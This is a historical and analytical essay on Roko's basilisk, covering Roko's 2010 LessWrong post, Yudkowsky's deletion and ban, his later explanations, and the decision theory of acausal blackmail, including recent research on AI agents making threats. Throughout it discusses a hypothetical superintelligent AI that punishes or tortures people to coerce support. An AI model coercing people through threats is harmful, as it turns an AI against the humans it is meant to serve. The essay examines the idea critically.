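# Yudkowsky's later explanations of the Roko's basilisk deletion, 2014 to 2016

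## Roko's 2010 post, its deletion and the ban

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future artificial intelligence would punish those who knew it might exist and did not do enough to bring it about. A user named Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog on rationality and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blog's founder, called Roko an idiot in the comments, deleted the post and banned further discussion of it. Until the ban ended in October 2015, LessWrong users could not explain on the site what Roko had argued or what they thought of it, and many outsiders took the ban as proof that the users believed him. From 2014 Yudkowsky publicly explained why he had deleted the post and insisted that he had never thought Roko was right.

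The two fullest accounts of the affair come from interested parties. Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* is LessWrong's own wiki page, which went up when the ban ended. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* comes from a sceptics' wiki whose editors had by then been writing mockingly about the affair for years. The two accounts agree on most of the events and quote several of the same texts at different lengths.

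### The ideas Roko drew on

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, according to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*. He had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. SIAI hoped for a "Friendly" AI, a superintelligent system that people could trust to pursue good ends on its own.

In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal of such a system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it roughly as doing what existing humans would want the AI to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and weigh all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI acts on these wishes only to the extent that most people, improved in this way, would want the same things.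 Yudkowsky had called the proposal obsolete by 2010, but according to RationalWiki, people were still discussing it as the plan for a Friendly AI.

Timeless decision theory (TDT), the subject of a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky, concerns how an agent should choose. Under the standard view, causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act will physically cause. The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. When the other player is an exact copy, a causal decision theorist reasons that the copy's move is independent and that defecting pays better whatever the copy does, so both defect and get $1. An agent following TDT also considers choices that are logically linked to its own. Because the two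 copies must make the same move, the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each, so the agent cooperates. This works only if both players follow TDT and both know it. The theory was also unfinished. According to RationalWiki, the 120-page paper postpones the formal statement of the decision procedure.

If the decisions of two copies in one room can be linked in this way, then in principle so can the decisions of agents who will never meet. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can each predict what the other will do. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld applies the idea to civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, and argues that taking their values into account makes it more likely that they take account of ours.

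Acausal blackmail is the hostile version of acausal trade, a threat that works only because the victim predicts the threatener. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, made up an example that RationalWiki reprints. In it, an AI named Egbert will torture puppies unless Tom Carmody of New York buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley. Tom and Egbert never meet, but Egbert has chosen to simulate a man who happens to imagine Egbert, and Tom takes what he imagined seriously enough to buy the books.

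Yudkowsky uses the term "information hazard", or "infohazard", throughout his later writing about the case. It means true or plausible information that may harm people if it spreads. Here the harm falls mostly on the person who learns the information.

### What Roko argued

The post was the second of a pair. In the first, on 22 July, Roko wrote about what he called the altruist's burden, the strain on people who want to give everything to preventing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or future) and who also have partners and families. RationalWiki summarises that post as saying that SIAI donors' partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. The sentence it quotes in a footnote is milder. It describes one person whose partner was pressing them to "participate less", and RationalWiki acknowledges in the footnote that the sentence does not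 mention money.

The post of 23 July, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", supposes that an intelligence explosion goes well and leaves a single superintelligent AI in charge, acting on humanity's CEV. Every day before the AI arrives, people die whom it could have saved, so by its own humane standards it would have been better to arrive sooner. The AI cannot change the past, but people in 2010 could try to predict what it would do, and if they expected it to punish the ungenerous, they might give more. An AI that reasoned only about physical effects would see no use in punishing anyone for a decision already made. One that reasoned along the lines of TDT might see its own policy and the donor's decision as linked, and so might have committed itself to the punishment in advance.

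The threat Roko described therefore applied to a narrow group. He wrote that the AI may have committed itself to punishing all potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income. People who had never heard of the problem were safe, since a threat they could not predict could not influence them. In the longer extract that RationalWiki prints, Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for those now ignoring the problem and a "living hell" for many of those now working on it, "say, the least generous half". People who had thought about this argument were the most exposed, because they had the best chance of modelling the AI's reasoning. Roko thought that giving more out of fear would not protect them, since anyone who reasoned that way was an even more attractive target. He called the arrangement unjust, but in an "oh-so-very utilitarian" way.

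RationalWiki adds that the AI would punish a simulation of the person, who might be long dead. This detail has become a standard part of the story, but it is not in the passages that either wiki quotes.

The "trick" in the post's title was Roko's way out for individuals. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one branch. Roko suggested that a buyer who had firmly resolved to give all the winnings to AI research would have kept his side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. A commenter asked whether Roko was really doing this, and he answered "sure". Another commenter thought one in a billion was too high a probability for such an AI. Roko asked why it should be so small, and added that with 10<sup>50</sup> lives at stake, even one in a billion could be enough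 to matter.

Roko concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI on CEV, since an AI that tortured its own supporters would be a disaster by the standards of the humans it was meant to serve. In the comments he asked for a change of plan, from CEV to "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When somebody objected that threats of torture would bring SIAI an angry mob sooner than donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He was not appealing for money, though the introduction to RationalWiki's article presents the basilisk as a fundraising device. The same article later quotes his request to drop CEV. The lottery scheme does end in a donation to AI research, which may have contributed to the confusion.

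Roko reported that one person at SIAI had already worried about this to the point of nightmares. According to RationalWiki, Roko was an intern at the institute, and people there were already discussing something like the basilisk by July 2010. As evidence, it cites two earlier LessWrong posts by Stuart Armstrong. The second, from March 2010, discussed acausal blackmail as Yudkowsky had described it at an SIAI workshop. That post is good evidence that people at the institute were discussing the general topic, but it does not establish that anyone there had combined it with CEV before Roko did.

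Accounts differ on how readers reacted to the post. RationalWiki reports that commenters complained that merely reading it had put them in greater danger. Alignment Forum reports that they broadly rejected the argument, mainly because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Some may well have been frightened, but RationalWiki's hostile account also describes the comments as full of refutations, which supports Alignment Forum's friendly account of the general opinion.

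### Yudkowsky's comment

Yudkowsky answered in the comment thread shortly after the post was published. He first quoted Roko's sentence about the person with nightmares, said he did not usually talk like this, and then wrote, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot."

In the next lines, written in capitals, Yudkowsky warned that people must not think in sufficient detail about superintelligences considering whether to blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to follow through. This reasoning applies the logic of acausal trade to threats. Such a threat can reach its victim only through the victim's own model of the threatener, so a victim without a detailed model gives the threatener nothing to act on.

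He then gave a general rule for dealing with distant agents, which was to take part in every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He called this an "obvious equilibrium". He said he could not prove the rule right until TDT was better worked out, but that people should treat it as obvious until then. If any such trading was worth doing, it was a job for a Friendly AI, which would probably also cancel out the effects of anyone giving in to real blackmail, so that nobody had a motive to attempt it.

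Yudkowsky said he was banning the post so that it would not "give people horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail people foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail. He doubted, however, that anyone foolish enough to do this knew the sufficient detail, and added in brackets, "I'm not sure I know the sufficient detail."

The rest of Yudkowsky's comment was about Roko's conduct. He wrote that people have to be really clever to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and that he was disheartened that they could be clever enough to do that but not clever enough to keep quiet about it. At the end, he explained his capital letters to puzzled readers by saying that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". He thought people should be extremely conservative about that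 sort of thing.

In the comment, Yudkowsky feared that the post could do harm but doubted that anyone alive knew enough to be harmed in the way Roko described. He did not explicitly say that Roko was wrong about CEV, an omission he later counted among his mistakes. The extract in RationalWiki's article ends with the rule about trades and threats, so a reader who knew only that extract would see the shouting but miss the reasons for the ban and Yudkowsky's doubt.

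### The deletion and its enforcement

Yudkowsky then removed the post and the whole discussion under it. Only RationalWiki gives a time for the removal, "within four hours", and it is unclear whether that means after the post or after the angry comment. He left a notice saying that the original post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would have been reason enough to shut it down even if nothing in it were true, "which is hopefully the case". He asked users to stop discussing the topic, warned that he would ban all comments on it, and ended with "KILLTHREAD", an expression from an older mailing list, SL4. Only RationalWiki reproduces the notice, but it cites a screen capture, and the concern for distressed readers matches the first of the two reasons in the comment.

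The discussion that disappeared included an exchange on how to tell blackmail apart from ordinary bargaining, a distinction on which Yudkowsky's own rule depended.

Yudkowsky had banned the topic but had not banned Roko, who nevertheless deleted all his posts and comments and left. GreaterWrong (2010), an alternative interface to LessWrong, lists a new post by him on 7 December that year, announcing the finalists of a $100 contest for the best article on efficient charity. Two days later, he commented on someone else's post about research careers from an account named "Formallyknownasroko". By then he agreed that spreading the idea was unwise. He wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas", and also wished he had never come across the link that first led him to transhumanism. He still put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500.

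The loudest protest against the ban came the same week. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (karma is the points users gain or lose through one another's votes), the user waitingforgodel recalled his promise, made seven weeks earlier, to raise existential risk by 0.0001% for every post or comment that LessWrong censored. Yudkowsky had now removed another post, and twenty minutes later waitingforgodel had, by his own estimate, kept the promise. He did so by sending an email or making a phone call to draw attention to a certain law. RationalWiki describes the recipients as right-wing bloggers who might help a harmful regulation to pass. He was also building a website to republish whatever LessWrong deleted. More than a hundred comments followed. Yudkowsky did not give in to the threat, which was how he had told his readers to treat blackmail from superintelligences.

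In the following years, moderators continued to remove comments about the basilisk, leaving "comment deleted" notices throughout later threads, and the site's written moderation policy gained a heading "Toxic mindwaste". Some users discussed the idea through hints and parables instead. RationalWiki fairly complains that most of the deleted comments were counterarguments, so people frightened by the idea lost the easiest way to find out what was wrong with it.

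### The name, and the Reddit thread of 2013

For some months users called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". The word "basilisk" came from David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", in which a man paints an image on a wall as an act of terrorism. The image, called a "basilisk" after the legendary creature that kills with a glance, kills viewers by forcing their minds into thoughts they are incapable of thinking. According to RationalWiki, the user jimrandomh pointed out the likeness to Langford's image in a comment on the original post, and cousin_it first wrote "Roko's basilisk" on 13 February 2011, in a comment on a draft book chapter about ethics and superintelligence. The phrase began to appear in Google's search trends in late 2012.

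On 5 February 2013 Yudkowsky used LessWrong to announce an official "uncensored thread" on Reddit, where he argued openly about the basilisk for the first time. The only detailed account of his part in the thread is RationalWiki's, which is unfriendly to him. According to it, he tried to replace the name "Roko's basilisk" with "the Babyfucker", and he kept telling his opponents that their arguments were flawed but refused to say how, because the details might be dangerous. RationalWiki's editors treat this reason as a pretext, but it is at least consistent with his 2010 comment, in which he wanted people to stop working out the details at all. In an exchange on Reddit he also confirmed Mitchell Porter's summary of his views, which was that nobody could show that it was safe to openly discuss acausal trade with possible superintelligences.

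## The decision theory in Yudkowsky's 2014 replies

Yudkowsky gave his fullest technical answer to Roko in the summer of 2014, in a Reddit thread about the basilisk on r/Futurology. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article that treats such thought experiments as implicit religion, cites one of his comments there, dated 4 August. Alignment Forum quotes the technical answer at length. He wrote that for the basilisk to "work", somebody would have to think a thought that gave a future superintelligence an incentive to hurt them, and he saw "some pretty huge obstacles" to that.

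### Punishment after the fact

Yudkowsky began with the objection most of Roko's readers had made in 2010, that an AI that already exists would only waste resources by punishing people for past decisions. In terms of causal decision theory, the punishment would have to physically cause a better past, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one.

Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter, because the same theory makes even two exact copies defect in the prisoner's dilemma, a result that many people reject. He pointed out that his own TDT was only one of many challenges to this result in the academic literature. He wrote that if we formalise blackmail the same way, most of those challenges also count against the obvious reason the basilisk would fail. An agent that keeps an unenforceable promise because its choice is linked to someone else's might carry out a threat for the same reason.

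Cooperation can be the better choice even when the link between the two players' moves is imperfect. In the MIRI paper *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) considered it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will make the same move as you 90% of the time. If each player gets $10 when both cooperate and $1 when both defect, and a lone defector gets $15 while the other player gets nothing, cooperating with such an opponent brings $9 on average and defecting brings $2.40. Cooperating has the higher average payoff whenever the moves match more than 62.5% of the time.

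### Alice and Bob

Alignment Forum shows how the blackmail might work between two agents who follow TDT or updateless decision theory (UDT), a later theory by the cryptographer Wei Dai. Alice lives before Bob, a program that does things she likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. She knows his source code exactly and is certain that he will exist one day. She therefore knows, before anyone has built him, what he will do, and this seems to force her to pay.

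If Bob followed causal decision theory, the threat would fail. He would see Alice's decision as already made and independent of his own, so he would not punish her. Alice could see this in his code and keep her money. Under TDT or UDT, Bob can reason that Alice's accurate model of him is in effect a copy of him. If he is the sort of program that would not punish her, she will have foreseen this and kept the money. He therefore has a reason to be the sort that punishes, even though the punishment comes too late to change her decision.

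In Roko's version, Alice is a donor in 2010 and Bob is the AI acting on humanity's CEV. The example assumes that Alice has Bob's code and knows that he will exist. Yudkowsky next objected that no human is in her position.

### What a human would have to know

Under TDT, two players need to know certain things about each other before they can cooperate, even when both are trying to. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail, even if they deliberately tried. He had expressed a similar doubt in his angry 2010 comment.

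The knowledge has to be very good because Bob has a reason to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player cooperates because she expects the other to cooperate too, the other does best by defecting, which gets him $15 instead of $10. A blackmailing AI would defect by skipping the torture, so that it benefits from people's belief in the punishment without using resources to carry it out. Alice has reason to fear Bob only if she can rule this out. Yudkowsky allowed that two AIs with strong knowledge of each other, both keen to cooperate, might manage to establish this much trust. But he asked why a human would make such an effort, if a human even could, only to give a blackmailer a reason to follow through.

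In November 2014, a LessWrong user called Vaniver noticed a complication in Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that bluffs. Someone you meet can pretend to be more committed to a threat than he is, but an AI that nobody has built yet can't control how people imagine it, though they may well imagine it wrongly. This does not strengthen the argument for the basilisk, because Alice's belief in the threat still has to come from her own reasoning about Bob, which depends on how much she knows.

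Yudkowsky's answer depends mostly on this obstacle, since he had himself shown a way around the point about wasted resources. It is a judgement about what people knew in 2014, not a theorem, but it is hard to dispute. Soares and Fallenstein argue that imperfect prediction may be enough to link two agents, but the 90% accurate predictors in one of their examples are programmers who know the inner workings of their own AI, while Roko's readers had no code to look at. Yudkowsky added that he was keeping other obstacles to himself in case this one had a flaw, so his readers could not check his whole case. He concluded that, so far as he knew, the basilisk did not work and "nobody has actually been bitten by it".

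### Ignoring the blackmailer

In another comment, Yudkowsky wrote that there was about zero probability that a Friendly AI would torture people who had not helped bring it into existence. He said that if he had ever expected a particular design to do so, he would just have built a different AI. He added that, according to his decision theories, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats (and meta-blackmail threats and so on)". RationalWiki quotes the comment without a date, but it is probably from November 2014, when a LessWrong user mentioned having just read something very similar.

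If Yudkowsky was right about this, Alice would not have to give in to Bob even if she knew his code perfectly. She could commit in advance to Yudkowsky's 2010 rule of trading but ignoring blackmail, and Bob would have no reason to threaten her.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a threatener gains 10 if the victim obeys and loses 1 by punishing a refusal. If the victim obeys with probability *p*, the expected gain from committing to the threat is 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1. This is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The threatener gains 4.5 on average if the victim obeys half the time, but loses 1 if the victim always refuses, so it does better not to threaten someone it knows will refuse.

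The protection depends on the threatener knowing who will refuse. If it cannot tell people apart, it has to go by the average. When two people in eleven obey, threatening all eleven gains it 20 and loses it 9, and the nine who refused are punished. If the loss from each punishment falls from 1 to 0.01, the threatener has a net gain as soon as more than 1 person in 1,001 obeys. A superintelligence might need very few resources to punish someone.

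RationalWiki rarely agrees with Yudkowsky, but it too advises frightened readers to ignore acausal blackmail. It also addresses the worry that an AI might be unable to recognise refusers. It argues that a simulation of you that did not predict your refusal would be a poor one, so an AI that punished it would be punishing somebody else. This may reassure people who expect to die before such an AI exists, but the AI could punish anyone still alive without simulating them.

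### Jiro's objection

A LessWrong user called Jiro proposed a way round the refusal policy in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a November 2014 discussion thread about a webcomic that had mentioned the basilisk. The AI could commit to punishing everyone who refuses, including those on whom the punishment is wasted. It would lose a little whenever it met a refuser, but its reputation for punishing regardless would make enough other people give in. Jiro compared the AI to a terrorist whose ideology sometimes makes him act against his own interests, but also makes people who know about it more likely to do what he wants.

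The AI could commit itself even after the human did, as long as it had not yet learned what the human had decided. Jiro compared that decision to something inside a box the AI had not opened. A human could in theory make the opposite commitment, but Jiro thought most people probably wouldn't be able to.

Another user, bogus, replied that committing first is meaningless when the two sides never interact. Each agent either is or isn't the kind that gives in to threats, and the other reasons about which kind it is. He also thought that an AI powerful enough to make such threats could offer plenty of rewards and would do better to trade. Jiro answered that a mixture of rewards and punishments might work best. A third user, wedrifid, objected that an AI cannot commit to anything before it exists, and that the timing of the decision is irrelevant. But he did not think refusal made anyone entirely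 safe, because other people might give in and build the AI. Bogus admitted that he did not think anybody, including himself, understood acausal trade.

Jiro's AI commits itself without knowing what any one person will do. With the numbers above, it gains from this if it expects more than 1 person in 11 to obey, so Jiro was right that refusing does not automatically make a threat irrational. But the AI loses if it expects nearly everyone to refuse. If the victim is sure to refuse, the threatener's best policy is to leave her alone. If the threatener is sure to punish, and the punishment is worse than the demand, the victim's best policy is to obey. Both outcomes are stable, and the payoffs don't determine which one the players will reach. Yudkowsky's claim that rational agents ignore blackmail therefore needs a further reason why the victim's policy, rather than the threatener's, should be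 the fixed one.

### A rule for the ultimatum game

Yudkowsky gave something like a reason in a later comment, which Alignment Forum quotes without a date. The comment did not mention Roko. It discussed commitment races, in which each side rushes to commit first so that the other has to give way. His example was the ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10 but get nothing if they fail to agree on the split. Yudkowsky considers $5 each to be fair. If somebody demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then gets slightly less than $5 on average (6 × 5/6 = 5), so demanding more than a fair share gains nothing. He thinks the demander cannot avoid this by committing earlier.

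A person who always gave in to the $6 demand would collect $4, while one who follows the rule averages about $3.33, because one time in six both players go home with nothing. In return, no one who can predict him has a reason to make the demand. The rule is also gentler than a flat refusal, since he gives in most of the time. Blackmail differs from dividing $10 because the threatener has no fair share to begin with, but similar arithmetic applies. In the example with gains of 10 and costs of 1, the threat is unprofitable if the victim obeys less than one time in eleven.

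Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the correct version of this reasoning to generalise to all cases, but he did not show that it does. The rule also relies on a shared idea of what is fair. If someone sincerely thinks $6 is his fair share and is equally firm, both players will sometimes end up with nothing.

Yudkowsky had a separate objection to threats of torture. He used the term "utility function inverter" for an agent that threatens to bring about whatever its victim most wants to avoid. He thought sane agents should oppose such tactics because nobody wants to live in a world where they are a normal part of bargaining. This gives agents a reason to want a norm against blackmail, but it does not establish that they will get one.

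### What has been proved

The Alignment Forum's page, published in October 2015, stated that nobody had solved the problem of defining a "blackmail-free equilibrium" or formally demonstrated that theories such as TDT and UDT give in to blackmail. The term means a stable arrangement in which agents trade and nobody gains by threatening. Yudkowsky had called this arrangement an "obvious equilibrium" in 2010.

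Soares and Fallenstein came closest to a proof of refusal. In their example, an honest researcher can release a virus that will cost both him and a wealthy AI at least $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, an AI following causal decision theory would rather pay $100 million than lose at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but he would not release it against an AI that would refuse to pay.

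They then suppose a harder case in which the researcher stole the AI's original code before it could rewrite itself. The causal AI now regards the stolen copy's choices as independent of its own, so it sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the improvement.

A version of UDT based on mathematical proofs gets this right. The AI lists the outcomes from best to worst (0, −100 and −150) and searches for a proof that one of its policies leads to the best outcome. It finds none for paying, since an AI that pays gets blackmailed. It finds one for refusing, because the researcher's copy of the AI would also refuse and he would not blackmail the AI, so the AI refuses.

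The derivation is real, but it covers only a blackmailer who can predict his victim and holds back when he expects a refusal. It does not cover Jiro's AI, which punishes regardless. The procedure also requires a machine that can tell whether a proof exists, which no actual computer can do in general. It also still lacks a satisfactory account of what would happen if a program produced an output that it does not produce. If the AI can prove that a program will not take some action, every statement about what would follow from that action becomes provable, including that it leads to the best possible outcome.

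The same paper includes a game in which a UDT agent loses to a human. Each writes down a number from 0 to 10 and is paid that many dollars if the total is no more than 10. The human reasons that the agent will predict his choice, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein found it "uncomfortable" that the better predictor should lose. This is close to what Jiro had in mind, since the human wins by fixing his demand without looking at what the agent will do. Yudkowsky's ultimatum rule would have denied the human his $9 slightly more than four times in nine, but the UDT of 2015 did not contain that rule.

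Two years later, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented a successor to these theories. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, taking into account everywhere that procedure is being run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that such agents resist extortion. In one of their examples, a woman has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or it is true and she will not. FDT recommends refusing, since paying has no effect on termites. This is sound, but causal decision theory also recommends refusing, and the letter contains no threat. The example counts against evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the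 best news, and has little bearing on Roko's AI.

They also claimed, more generally, that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They made this claim conditional on someone finding a satisfactory formal definition of fairness.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explained why he had asked for major revisions when he refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, which then rejected it. Suppose a blackmailer who can ruin you demands $1, and you will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. It doesn't help you that refusers rarely get blackmailed, because you are already being blackmailed. He conceded that neither side could prove its view from neutral premises. His objection to refusing is weaker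 in the case of the basilisk than in ordinary blackmail, because nobody has received a demand from Roko's AI, and a person deciding how to respond to the idea is choosing a policy in advance.

Schwarz's technical complaint is more serious. Under FDT, an agent must suppose that a mathematical function gives a different output from its actual one, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out what would follow. Soares and Fallenstein had admitted much the same gap in UDT. Schwarz also doubted that resisting blackmail requires a new theory. A proud or vengeful person who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay will also deter blackmail, and that person's refusal is rational under causal decision theory.

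Research on AI agents has since taken up similar problems. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which studies agents that respond to one another's code, cites work showing that the ability to simulate others can help agents cooperate when distrust is the only barrier, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. The paper says it is unresolved how robust such arrangements are, even when the agents can read each other's programs. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided promise leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Conditional promises ("I will cooperate if you do") can, but they require the agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. This supports Yudkowsky's point about how much the two sides would need to know.

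The danger Jiro described is now also a recognised topic. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that mechanisms that let AI agents make credible promises also let them make credible threats, and that incompatible commitments could produce a commitment race. None of these works defines a blackmail-free equilibrium, and some recent experiments do not assume that a sensible agent refuses every threat. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a default prompt tells a language model never to give in to empty or silly threats, such as a protester's vow to stop watering his houseplants, and always to give in to highly effective ones.

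## His stated reasons for the deletion, compared with the 2010 record

Yudkowsky also used Reddit to explain why he had deleted Roko's post. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, called him an idiot and then deleted the post. He warned readers not to invent motives for him, since they had no direct access to his reasons, and not to trust internet trolls who claimed to know them. But he and several others wrote about the deletion in 2010, and his later account mostly agrees with those earlier ones.

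### The date of the admission

Wikipedia dates his expression of regret to 2015, which is probably too late. That date may come from a LessWrong post in October 2015, where Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, quoted the passage. But LessWrong users were already linking to Yudkowsky's August 2014 r/Futurology replies in the November 2014 thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One of them, FiftyTwo, gave him "kudos" for admitting that he had messed up the original deletion. Nobody in the thread quoted the words about yelling, so it is not quite certain that the passage comes from those replies, but August 2014 is much more likely than 2015.

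He may have made a narrower admission years earlier. In late 2010, a researcher who had been working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote on LessWrong that deleting the post was clearly a mistake and that Yudkowsky recognised this too. Another user thought Yudkowsky regretted only that he hadn't persuaded Roko in private to take the post down, and that he still preferred a noisy deletion to leaving it up.

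The 2014 passage can be read the same way. Yudkowsky regretted the yelling and the lack of disclaimers, but wrote of the deletion itself that "on my worldview there was no reason not to". RationalWiki reports that he also called removing the post "a huge mistake", which is a stronger admission. It quotes only those words, without a date, so he may have meant the decision itself or only how badly it turned out.

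### Shock, and the part about CEV

Yudkowsky wrote that he yelled because he was "indignant to the point of genuine emotional shock". In his account, Roko thought he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture anyone who had it, and promptly posted it on the public internet. Roko had behaved badly by his own standards, whether or not the idea worked. The 2010 comment supports this part of the account, since much of it is a complaint that Roko had not kept quiet.

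He also wrote that he had never believed, even "for a fraction of a second", that Roko was right about an AI built on CEV. He considered that part a red herring, dropped it automatically and thought instead about the whole class of similar scenarios. He said he forgot that his readers were not professionals in the field and would not do the same.

Yudkowsky did not say any of this in 2010, but his wording then is consistent with it. His comment describes a threat from "superintelligences" and "distant blackmailers", and mentions a Friendly AI only as the remedy, which would be odd if he feared a Friendly AI. The researcher from Oxford also wrote in late 2010 that Yudkowsky had held his views on the subject before Roko's post, and that they were more general and did not concern failed attempts at Friendly AI. This researcher was close to SIAI and said that Roko had garbled some of his own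 work. He was hardly neutral, but he was well informed and wrote this years before the 2014 account.

The deletion notice is a little harder to reconcile with the claim, because in it Yudkowsky wrote that the issues discussed were "hopefully" not true. He had no need to hope if he found Roko's scenario obviously wrong. However, the word makes sense if he was already thinking about the whole class of scenarios.

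### The unknown variant

In 2014, Yudkowsky said he had deleted the post mainly because he was afraid that "some unknown variant" of the idea might present a real hazard. He had not concluded that Roko's version was probably hazardous. But the post seemed close to a large class of possible hazards, and he thought someone might find a way around the obvious objections to one of them.

This fits his doubt in 2010 that anyone, including himself, knew enough detail to be at risk. It is harder to reconcile with his remark that what Roko had done "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to do evil. There he was writing about Roko's actual post, and he didn't mention variants or anyone repairing the argument.

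The two accounts can be combined. Readers might have improved Roko's argument until it worked, and thinking about it in that much detail would have supplied the motive. The word "potentially" in the comment allows this reading. But few people could have worked it out from the comment alone, and the LessWrong users who discussed the deletion soon afterwards understood the danger differently. One wrote that Yudkowsky had explicitly called the post dangerous, and trusted his judgment because he knew far more about AI. Another, who had read the post, saw one danger that was unlikely but extremely bad and a lesser one that had already done harm. A third believed that Yudkowsky was worried about the community, having seen similar trouble on the SL4 mailing list.

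The second of these readers came closest to Yudkowsky's 2010 comment, which said the ban was meant to protect readers from nightmares and to deny superintelligences a motive for blackmail. A critic on LessWrong later complained that his explanations had varied between these two reasons. The complaint is unfair to the 2010 comment, which gives both in one sentence.

This criticism applies more strongly to the 2014 passage, which barely mentions the nightmares. In the notice, distress alone was enough reason for the deletion. In 2014, the harm Yudkowsky described depended on some variant of the idea working. People usually quote the passage with cuts, so he may have mentioned the distress too. If he didn't, he omitted his best reason, since distress is the only harm that anyone has reported.

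Yudkowsky also said he had "absolutely no idea" the affair would blow up as it did. It is believable that he didn't foresee the scale, but he did expect some trouble. His 2010 comment ended with a note to readers who might worry that he was as crazy as Roko. According to the Oxford researcher, he was willing to accept damage to SIAI's public image to prevent harm.

### Rejecting one version, fearing others

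Jiro thought people were giving Yudkowsky too much credit for his denials. He wrote in the November 2014 thread that Yudkowsky had "denied the exact version of the Basilisk that was causing trouble" but accepted the basilisk in principle. He wanted Yudkowsky to allow free discussion and to deny that anything like the basilisk could endanger anyone. When another user said that Yudkowsky had denied it many times, Jiro replied that a denial looks insincere while the ban continues.

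The user V_V made a similar case in 2015. He read the 2010 comment as evidence that Yudkowsky was genuinely scared and that he thought somebody could develop Roko's argument into a correct one. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had said this himself. The sentence about the unknown variant comes later in the passage V_V was quoting.

Bensinger was right that Yudkowsky had not hidden this, at least since 2014, and Jiro was right that the denials covered less than many readers supposed. But "accepts in principle" is too strong, because Yudkowsky saw large obstacles to any such blackmail and only meant that he could not rule out some version getting past them.

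ChristianKl, another LessWrong user, compared banning a subject over such a doubt to software security, where a programmer who sees no way for his code to fail should still assume there may be a hole in it and add safeguards. He also said that German nuclear power stations train their office workers not to cut themselves on paper, because they want everyone to take safety seriously. A user called anon85 answered that good programmers show their code to many experts and test it, whereas Yudkowsky was keeping the idea secret and looking for the mistakes alone. ChristianKl objected that public discussion was more like running untested code on a critical system, and that people with no use for the code could simply not run it.

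Yudkowsky and anon85 can both use the analogy because they disagree about what counts as running the code. If merely thinking about the argument is dangerous, every reviewer takes the risk that the review is supposed to prevent. But Yudkowsky believed that only a correct and very detailed version would be dangerous. If that is true, ordinary readers can look for flaws fairly safely, and anon85 has the better case.

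A former Wikipedia administrator who defended Yudkowsky on LessWrong gave a more modest version of his position. In this version, Roko's argument was silly, but in 2010 there was a non-negligible chance that a similar argument would work, so people shouldn't post about it in public until somebody had had time to check. This is a sensible argument for a delay but a poor one for a five-year ban, because it leaves open who would do the checking and how anyone would learn the result. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that experts on such hazards should never discuss them, even to explain why a particular proposal fails, in case somebody finds a way to repair it. Under that rule, an expert who had proved the whole class harmless could announce the conclusion but couldn't publish the proof.

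### An idea with no upside

Yudkowsky's last argument was meant to hold no matter how likely the basilisk was to be true. He wrote that reading about the idea could not benefit anyone and might do harm, and that it was wrong to push it in people's faces.

He compared the case to Langford's story "BLIT". As he recalled it, the villains spray walls with an image that kills anyone who sees it, using computer guidance so that they never see it themselves, and hope that it will erase some innocent mind. The good characters try to clean the walls. The comparison explains his indignation well, but Roko's post, unlike the image, made an argument that readers could refute, and the deletion removed their rebuttals too.

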